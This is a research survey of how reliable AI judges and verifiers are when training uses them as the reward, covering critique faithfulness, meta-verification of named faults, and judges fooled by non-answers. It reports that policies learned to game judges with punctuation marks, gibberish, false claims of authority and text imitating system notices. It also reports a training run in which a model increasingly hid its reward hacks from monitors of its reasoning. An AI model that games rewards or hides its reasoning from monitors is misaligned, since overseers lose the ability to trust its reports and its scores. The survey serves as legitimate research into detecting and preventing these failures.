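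The researchers also tried a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each with a quotation. It can't edit the notes afterwards and must score the summaries from the notes alone. This cut the share of revised verdicts to between 5 and 22 percent. Simply telling the judge to consider the four criteria left the share at 76 to 82 percent, but the printed prompt for that version still put the verdict before the explanation. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

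### Judges that gather their own evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a misleading cue can sway judges that are able to investigate for themselves. The judges graded the work of AI agents and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed every piece of work three times, then three more times with an added sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

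Across five datasets, the false note overturned about 11 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, 24 percent of Qwen3-235B's, 28 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's and 38 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's. A judge could reasonably give an expert's opinion some weight, but these judges often had much better evidence.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200 records and found them correct, both with and without the note giving the expert's opinion. With the note, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success but that it deferred to the expert, and it gave the work a failing grade. The explanation is faithful because the judge cited the expert's opinion as the deciding factor, and the run without the note confirms that it was.

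In another case, a research answer about film casts cited a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't include the link. The judge passed the answer in all three runs without the expert note and failed it in all three runs with it. It found the same facts each time, but with the note it treated the missing link as a serious fault. Its final explanation gave the missing link as the reason for the fail and didn't mention the expert.

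Brown and colleagues put both cases in a category called over-trust, in which the judge investigates much as before and reaches the same conclusion about the facts, but still reverses its verdict. A panel of three models, including Opus, classified 67 percent of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75 percent of Opus's as over-trust. Because the category includes both open deference and unacknowledged reweighing, these figures don't measure how many of the explanations were faithful.

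The note overturned more of the two Claude judges' verdicts in runs with more investigation steps, but fewer of the two open-weight judges' verdicts. These are only correlations, and harder cases may take more steps.

How a judge is trained may matter more than how long its reasoning is. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) studied models answering two-choice questions about images rather than judging answers. Ordinary chat models and models that had learned to reason by imitating examples almost never mentioned misleading hints, while models trained to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned them much more often. In separate tests on text, even the reasoning models seldom mentioned subtle cues, such as a pattern in the order of the answers. The image results give some reason to expect more disclosure from judges like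 J1, which learned through reinforcement learning, than from GenRM, which learned by imitation.

### Deleting, moving and replacing the critique

The simplest way to test whether a judge's critique affects its verdict is to forbid the critique. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that when judges had to answer without an explanation, weaker ones became much less consistent on difficult comparisons, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved. Clearly, writing an explanation helped the weaker judges. But forbidding it also removes the extra computation that comes with writing, so this test can't establish that the stated reasons were what helped.

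Another option is to put the critique after the verdict, so that it can't affect the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using small judges that checked medical and scientific answers against written criteria. Putting the verdict first was most accurate in five of eight settings, ahead of both critique-first judging and judging without a critique. A larger model also checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of the eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before it. A good match between critique and verdict is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, since the match was usually better when the critique couldn't have caused the verdict.

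Replacing the reasoning is a more direct test. The judge in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reasons in a compressed sequence of internal vectors instead of words. The experimenters changed one grading criterion, let the judge reason under the changed criteria, and inserted that reasoning into a prompt with the original criteria. The judge's preference moved towards the answer that the changed criterion favoured. The reasoning therefore carried information that affected the verdict, but people can't read it as a critique because it consists of vectors.

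Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found indirect evidence of a strong link between written critiques and verdicts. Xu recorded the probability that a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned to its verdict after writing out its reasoning. Across 279 responses, the median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. This suggests that the judge reached its conclusion in the written reasoning and then only copied it into the verdict.

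*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple measurements of a model's internal activity can predict its final answer before it writes any reasoning. When the experimenters altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it often changed its answer and sometimes wrote false premises to support the new one. These were general question-answering models, but a judge could also settle on its verdict before writing its reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues urge caution about experiments that edit the reasoning, because a hidden factor may influence both the reasoning and the answer. Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, so its response may not show how it normally behaves.

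### Contradictions and honest mistakes

A judge's critique can also contradict its verdict, which is a different problem from omitting the verdict's cause. Xu gave judges factual claims with mixed evidence and had them list the evidence on each side before choosing a verdict, which could be "conflicting". GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 27 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts on such claims. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because a judge could reasonably regard the opposing evidence as minor. Human annotators assigned the labels, and Xu started but didn't finish an independent recheck of the "conflicting" ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives clearer examples from mathematics, in which a judge names the student's key error but still awards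 more marks than the expert grader did.

A critique can also be faithful but wrong. The database judge that deferred to a mistaken expert is one example. Another would be a judge that misremembered the clinical guideline, wrote that 780 mEq within four hours was safe, and gave the answer a 9 for that reason.

A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing the critique with the verdict, and can catch a mistake by checking the critique's claims against the answer or a reference. But finding a cause of the verdict that the critique omits takes an experiment, such as a label swap, and the experimenter has to think of the right cue to change.

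### What independent checking can rescue

One reply is that a critique can be useful even if it's unfaithful. If a judge writes that 780 mEq risks overcorrection, a physician can confirm the danger without knowing whether it affected the score. A developer can correct a wrong calculation that a critique points out, or throw away a verdict whose critique misquotes the answer. A critique used this way gives people claims to check, and its value depends on whether those claims are true.

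This reply works well when people act on the claims themselves, but less well when training uses the score, because the claims can be true without affecting the score. Readers also can't tell from the claims how much weight the judge gave each fault, or how it will score the next answer.

GRPO makes the gap worse because it rewards only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers all recommend the full 780 mEq, and the judge correctly criticizes the dose in every one. It scores three answers 3 and the fourth 4, only because the fourth sounds more confident. A physician who checked the four critiques would find every statement true. But the shared fault cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the confident answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. Training would then make the policy more confident about a dangerous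 dose. To catch this, a developer would have to rewrite the answers in the same tone and score them again.

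## Whether the faults a critique names are real

A critique can name a fault that doesn't exist. Suppose a judge correctly gives the 780 mEq bicarbonate answer a 3, but says the multiplication is wrong, when 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780. If training rewards the judge only for its score, this critique gets the same reward as one that points out the dangerous dose.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe this gap in a verifier that they trained to grade mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the verifier reads the whole argument, lists the faults it finds and gives one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward was at first

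reward = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the output contains the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives a fatally flawed proof a 0 gets the full reward, whether it found the real flaw or invented one.

### Grading the critique

The remedy is a second judge, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's critique. It decides whether the named faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning rewarded the meta-verifier for matching their grades. Its own grade then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

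reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Under the grading instructions, a critique gets 0 if every fault it names is unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all the faults are real, its wording is accurate, and the score it assigns fits them. A critique that names no faults also passes, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

The table shows some rewards under these rules, assuming the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. The third column was the whole reward before the change.

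| Expert's score | What the verifier does | R_score | R_meta | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives 0, names the real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Gives 0, names the real error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Gives 0, invents every fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Gives 1, names no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gives 0.5, names the real error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Gives 1, names no faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

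A verifier no longer gains by inventing faults. But the last two rows are equal, so a verifier that misses a minor error does as well as one that finds it and adds a false complaint. Because the new factor does not penalize omissions, a cautious verifier could name only the fault it is surest of, provided that fault is serious enough to justify the score.

On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. A test of score accuracy would therefore have missed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier that graded the critiques had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what this meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians would have to grade the critiques afresh to tell how much.

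### Labelling proofs without experts

As a policy gets better at writing proofs, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a proof. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it m times, and the critique counts as valid if most of those assessments confirm its findings. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

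Suppose eight critiques give a proof the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and k is 2. The proof gets a 0 only if the meta-verifier's vote upholds both of the harshest critiques, so one invented fault isn't enough to fail it. Missed faults are harder to guard against. If each critique has a one-in-five chance of catching a certain error, eight independent critiques will all miss it about 17 percent of the time, and critiques from the same model probably tend to miss the same errors. If they all miss it, the flawed proof could enter the training data with a perfect score.

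In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts completely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

They also trained the policy to criticise its own proofs, because it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score makes up 0.76 of the policy's reward, and the accuracy and quality of its self-critique make up 0.24. A policy that writes a proof scoring zero but correctly identifies the error gets 0.24, while one that calls the same proof correct gets nothing.

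Mathematicians gave the finished system's best proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own verification attempts. This is good independent evidence that the verifier's approval is a sign that a proof is correct in competition mathematics, but weaker evidence that the faults it names in rejected proofs are real.

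### Real faults that don't matter

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested whether strong models acting as judges reject flawed proofs for valid reasons. They collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. A language model then compared each judge's critique with the experts' notes.

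The eleven judges rejected an average of about 57 percent of the invalid proofs. When a rejection counted only if its reasons were sound, the average fell by 12.3 points, to about 45 percent. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3 to 55.1 percent, so it gave inadequate reasons for roughly one in four of its correct rejections.

The same judge wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or trivial choices of notation as serious errors. Nitpicks like these can be harder to catch than invented faults, because a reviewer who confirms that a step is missing may approve the critique without asking whether any mathematician would have written the step out. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, was too lenient. It rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112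 for GPT-5.5.

Kong and colleagues then trained the smaller model with rewards for verdicts only, and it rejected 67.3 percent of invalid proofs in a held-out test. When they rewarded its reasons as well, it rejected 72.1 percent and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference may reflect just a few of them. Still, better reasons seem to have led to better verdicts, which did not happen in DeepSeek's experiment. One possible explanation is that Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier the experts' notes, so it could also penalize critiques for missing faults.

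### Reasons the judge never mentions

Precision is the share of a critique's named faults that are real, and recall is the share of the real faults that the critique names. DeepSeek's meta-verifier mostly checks precision. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the Qwen team at Alibaba measured something closer to recall for judges that compare two answers to everyday requests.

The team started from a dataset in which people had chosen between two answers and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, dropping vague remarks and repetitions, and the team kept the cases with three to seven points. Each judge had to list five reasons before giving its verdict. Another model then compared every human reason i with every judge's reason j and gave the pair a match score s_ij between 0 and 1. The final measure is called rationale consistency:

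S = the largest possible sum of s_ij when each reason may be used only once

rationale consistency = the average of S / (number of human reasons) over all comparisons

The one-use rule stops a judge from covering several human reasons with one broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better".

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a length limit of 100 and the message "play your game in advance". The human experts preferred answer B and made four points: A uses hashtags, breaks the length limit and never names the product, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and matched three of the four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too but matched none of them. It credited B for its emojis and for saying that its advertisements were under 100 characters.

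A reader can check some of this by counting characters. The first slogan in answer A has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without, so whether it breaks the limit depends on whether hashtags count. Even the reasons humans gave are debatable.

Across the benchmark, o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4 on that measure. A judge may have good reasons that the human annotators didn't write down, and a judge that gives five reasons can't cover an annotators' list of seven, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60 percent of the judge's reasons were wrong. The ranking of the models seems fairly robust, since replacing the matching model barely changed the scores, and a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with different annotators gave a similar order.

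The Qwen team calls a right choice made for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well during training to protect different goals of its own. Such goals aren't needed to explain o3-mini's verdict on the advertisements, since the model may simply have relied on surface features that often go with the better answer.

Training on verdicts alone made the problem worse. It lowered one judge's rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The team then multiplied two rewards:

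reward = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, and R_rationale measures how well the judge's reasons match the human ones. With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. Verdicts also improved on JudgeBench, where the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0, compared with 75.7 for the same model trained on verdicts alone, and the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1, compared with 70.0. A policy trained against the larger judge scored 69.1 on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62.0 for a policy trained against the verdict-only version of that judge.

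### When a person reads the critique

Precision and recall also matter when a critique is meant to help a human reviewer. Two OpenAI studies gave early evidence that critiques can help. One of them, Saunders and colleagues' *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had inserted deliberately to mislead.

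In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer into a mistake. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports.

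Those models were far weaker than today's, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the division of labour is still in use. Before Shao and colleagues automated their labelling, they had the verifier write several critiques of each proof to point their experts to possible errors. They found that reviewing the critiques was easier than searching the proofs from scratch, which persuaded them that a model could take over the reviewing.

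### Who checks the meta-verifier?

Shao and colleagues' observation is the usual reply to the objection that a meta-verifier would need its own checker, and so on without end. Someone looking for an error in a proof has to consider every step and everything that might be missing, but someone told that step 5 divides by a number that could be zero only has to look at step 5. Because the second job is easier, the meta-verifier should make fewer mistakes than the verifier, and the chain of checkers can stop there.

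Kong and colleagues' data support this reply less strongly than they first appear to. Their meta-verifier, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human experts 96.7 percent of the time, while the same model used as an ordinary verifier rejected only 38.7 percent of invalid proofs. But the meta-verifier was given the experts' notes, so it only had to compare a critique with them. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such notes. It has to judge whether a named fault is real, which is probably easier than finding the fault but harder than matching it to an expert's note.

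Another level of checking may not be the best use of computing power. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of labelling the individual steps of mathematical solutions. In one method, a model checked a solution, criticised its own check and then revised it. In another, the model checked the solution 16 times independently, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. Both produced better training data than a single check, but voting worked best. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority vote matched their labels 89 percent of the time, and a single check 76 percent. However, voting used many more model calls than self-criticism, so the comparison didn't give both methods equal computing power.

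Rahman and colleagues also found that giving the checker the correct final answer could mislead it. The checker tended to accept flawed steps if the solution reached that answer, and to reject sound steps if the solution didn't. A key seems to help most when it identifies the faults themselves, as Kong and colleagues' notes do.

In practice, the regress stops at human labels. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' grades, and its reliability on new proofs depends on how much they resemble the proofs the mathematicians graded. The reply is also weaker outside mathematics. A physician can check a claim about overcorrection against a guideline, but confirming a critique's claim that a story's dialogue is flat may be no easier than judging the dialogue in the first place. The reply also doesn't apply to omissions, because the meta-verifier can't check a fault that nobody has named.

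### Teaching a judge to sound right

Rewarding critiques creates another risk, because a judge may learn to write reasons that satisfy the checker without judging any better.

The Qwen team saw one version of this when they rewarded reasons alone. The judge learned to produce matching reasons and then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying by R_outcome removed the incentive, but the formula for R_rationale leaves another opening. The judge's reasons form an ordered list, and

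R_rationale = Σ (share of the first k reasons that match) / (number of human reasons), summed over every position k that holds a matching reason

Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first three reasons all match. The reward is (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. If the judge then adds ten guesses at the end of its list and none match, the reward is still 0.75, and a lucky guess would raise it. False reasons lower the reward only when they come before true ones. The team limited judges to five reasons in its tests but not in training, so a judge could have padded the end of its list during training without lowering its reward.

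After training, the judge's reasons looked better. The team classified 98.7 percent as citing concrete evidence, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. But the judge still recovered only 37 percent of the human reasons in the kinds of task it had trained on. In creative writing, which it hadn't trained on, training raised the figure only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent. The judge may have learned what a good reason looks like better than it learned which reasons matter to people.

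A model's account of its work can drift from the work itself during training. Google analysed a small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. It published the results in a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

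Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run didn't contribute to any production model, and it involved a policy's reasoning about its own task, not a judge's critique of someone else's answer. In a newsletter post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's general policy of avoiding training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning or using their output as a training signal.

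DeepSeek's method doesn't necessarily conflict with that policy. Its reward applies to the verifier's final response, so a developer could leave any earlier reasoning unrewarded and read it for signs of trouble. Unlike much private reasoning, the final critique also makes claims about a text that other people can read, so if a judge invents an error in step 5, they can check that step.

But the Google model learned to leave things out, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't penalise omissions. A judge that marks an answer down for its hesitant tone could name a real but minor error instead, and the meta-verifier would give that critique full marks. Finding the real cause of the lower mark would still take a cue-swap test.

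## Wrong answers that judges accept, and which ones training finds

Judges are easiest to test on problems with known answers. On a mathematics problem, for example, a developer can show the judge a reference answer and ask only whether the policy's answer matches it. This should be one of the simplest tasks for a judge, and researchers can count the judge's mistakes.

Precision and recall here apply to answers instead of named faults. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

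### Rules, models and a mixture of both

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong open-weight model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. About 99 percent or more of the answers each checker accepted were correct. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings of text, accepted only about 86 percent of the correct answers, while the two that can parse mathematical notation accepted 92 to 93 percent. These shares tended to fall as the models improved, because stronger models solve harder problems whose correct answers the rules often reject. On a dataset of general science questions, the checkers accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers.

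The researchers had a small language model review every answer the rules rejected, to recover those that were correct. A policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent for one trained with the rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better checker. On the answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent. But the more accurate checker was a worse reward. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward jumped while the scores GPT-4o separately gave its answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit either a single punctuation mark or a long string of random characters, and the checker accepted both. In a similar run on the science questions, the policy scored 35.9 percent on a test of graduate-level science, down slightly from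 36.4 percent before training.

This checker was a reasoning judge. One problem was to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, and the policy answered with a single punctuation mark. In its critique, the judge treated the mark as an expression containing 0.3 and explained why that expression equals 0.3. In another critique, it copied out a string of gibberish and declared it equivalent to the reference answer without comparing the two. Anyone who read either critique would spot the mistake immediately, but the training loop used only the verdict.

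### Testing judges with non-answers

Huang and colleagues then tested 16 judges with 13 kinds of non-answer, including bare punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct, and text that imitates system instructions. They paired each kind with 471 problems and counted how often a judge accepted it. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Writes reasoning first | Accepted, average of all kinds (%) | Accepted, worst kind (%) |
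|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | 23.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Yes | 12.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Yes | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | Yes | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 7.7 | 28.5 |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| xVerify-3B | No | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Larger judges mostly did better, but a large model specialized in mathematics was still easy to fool. Fine-tuning made the small DeepSeek model more accurate on ordinary answers but also more likely to accept non-answers. The two xVerify models, which are discriminative verifiers, accepted almost none.

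The discriminative verifier also held up in training. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the model half of the hybrid. At every checkpoint they list, up to step 550, the policy's average reward was within 0.004 of the average under GPT-4o's grading. The policy solved 21.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems, more than any policy they trained on the same data with another checker.

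They suggest that the gap arises because a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, and because training on plain correct-or-incorrect labels teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

### Judges that answer in one word

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges that don't write out reasoning, which helps to separate those explanations. They found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, that could see the reference answers. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. For 94 percent of 5,000 new questions, it wrote only the same short phrase, to the effect that its reasoning would follow. The judge marked about 90 percent of the policy's answers correct.

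They then tested twelve judges with ten near-empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six generic opening phrases in four languages. The general-purpose judges had to answer only yes or no, and had instructions to reject anything unclear or incomplete. Averaged over five datasets, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 12.4 percent, and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. Phrases with similar meanings also fooled GPT-4o, so a list of banned phrases would not be enough.

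Leaving out the reasoning therefore doesn't protect a judge by itself. Training on labels seems to matter more. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6 percent of the near-empty responses as released, but only 1.1 percent after other researchers had fine-tuned it on 160,000 answers labelled yes or no. Huang and colleagues' vulnerable checker had learned by imitating written critiques instead. (The comparison is only suggestive, because the training data differed in other ways too.)

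Zhao and colleagues removed most of the remaining errors by training a judge to reject the opening sentences of solutions. They had GPT-4o-mini write worked solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restates the task. They labelled these sentences "no", added them to the 160,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The model then accepted 0.1 percent of the near-empty responses, although its training data had included none of those exact responses.

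A judge can also avoid accepting wrong answers by being so strict that it rejects many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, mentions a reward model that accepts only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejects 39.2 percent of correct ones. The repaired judge avoided this problem. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the original Qwen2.5-7B.

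### Reasoning, voting and the question itself

In GenRM's experiments, written reasoning and voting made judges more accurate when they had no reference answer. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on their near-empty responses. Four judges each reasoned step by step five times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the percentage of these responses accepted before and after adding reasoning and voting.

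| Judge | General questions | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 → 34.6 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 → 5.3 | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 → 30.8 | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 → 43.4 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 |

The effect varies by judge and subject, and it was severe for one judge. Voting can remove occasional mistakes but not ones the judge makes almost every time.

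Removing the question from the prompt helped much more. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, the share it accepted fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on competition mathematics. They suspect that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves, match their own solution to the reference and overlook the submitted answer. A judge can't do this without seeing the question. On one set of broader reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. A judge may need the question there to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

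Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2 percent of the non-answers in Huang and colleagues' tests and 66.8 percent in Zhao and colleagues'. The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose models left out the question and asked the judge to reject nonsense, although the two sets of non-answers also differed. A false-positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

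### How newer judges do

Two judges released in 2026 show that progress has been uneven. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested both on the same 471 problems, using one example of each of 14 kinds of non-answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted a generic opening phrase on 1.5 percent of the problems, a single affirmative word on 0.4 percent, and none of the others. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly everything, but it accepted one punctuation mark on 84.7 percent of the problems. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 kinds would be only about 6 percent, which would hide a flaw large enough to ruin a training run.

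Newer judges also make ordinary mistakes, and they still err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small and large judges, accepted wrong answers made up roughly 60 to 65 percent of the errors for the three best small judges.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a judge compares some of an agent's actions with reference actions. When the developers used this judge to provide the reward in training, the agent learned to produce outputs that overwhelmed the judge on search tasks. The exploitation stopped after they added a general check on output style.

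### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A list of the non-answers a judge accepts doesn't show which ones a policy will find in training. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, the policy exploited the fine-tuned checker but not the original DeepSeek model, although that model accepted 12.3 percent of non-answers. They guessed that their policies weren't strong enough to find the original model's flaws.

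Lyu and colleagues propose a more exact explanation. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the combined rate the pattern's exposure, and in accepted answers per training step it is

exposure = answers per step × share of the policy's answers that use the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

Each step of their runs used 256 answers, 8 for each of 32 prompts. In one run, 2.13 percent of the starting policy's answers claimed special authority for being correct, and the judge accepted such claims 61 percent of the time. Another 0.59 percent claimed to have a proof without giving one, and the judge accepted those 90 percent of the time.

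- claim of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 accepted answers per step
- missing proof: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 accepted answers per step

The policy first exploited the claim of authority, which had the highest exposure, rather than the missing proof, which had the highest false-positive rate. With the same judge but a different starting policy, the missing proof had an exposure of 3.2 and was exploited first. Text imitating a system notice was more common in that policy's answers, but its exposure was only 1.4 because the judge accepted it just 30 percent of the time.

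The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that almost never produced such patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues added all 14 kinds to the examples used to fine-tune it before GRPO, at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent each. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that each kind had a different share in each policy. They recorded each exposure score before training began.

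In 12 of the 36 runs, the policy exploited a flaw. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest rate of production in 2. No policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, and none exploited xVerify. The false-positive rate was still a good predictor of whether a policy would exploit a pattern. In a randomly chosen pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern, the exploited one had the higher false-positive rate about 94 percent of the time and the higher exposure about 97 percent of the time.

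The results also fit what Huang and colleagues saw. Policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the original model in only one. That was also the only run in which a pattern's exposure to the original model exceeded 1.92. On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned checker was more accurate than the original model, at 97.9 percent against 93.3 percent.

Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is far from normal practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs, each with only two patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which pattern would be exploited first. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

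Exposure also gives a rough date. A pattern took off after the policy had collected a few hundred rewards for it, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait:

predicted step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For the claim of authority, this predicts that exploitation will begin at about step 82, with a range of 44 to 153. The policy began exploiting it at step 60, which is within that range.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

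Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, the policy did not learn to exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

The cause seems to be the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets

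advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers in a group, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.54. These values are slightly lower than the method used earlier would give, because the formula uses the sample standard deviation. On a hard problem, an accepted non-answer is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts several correct answers, so the non-answer gets a smaller advantage. Across the runs with vulnerable judges, an accepted exploit on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem.

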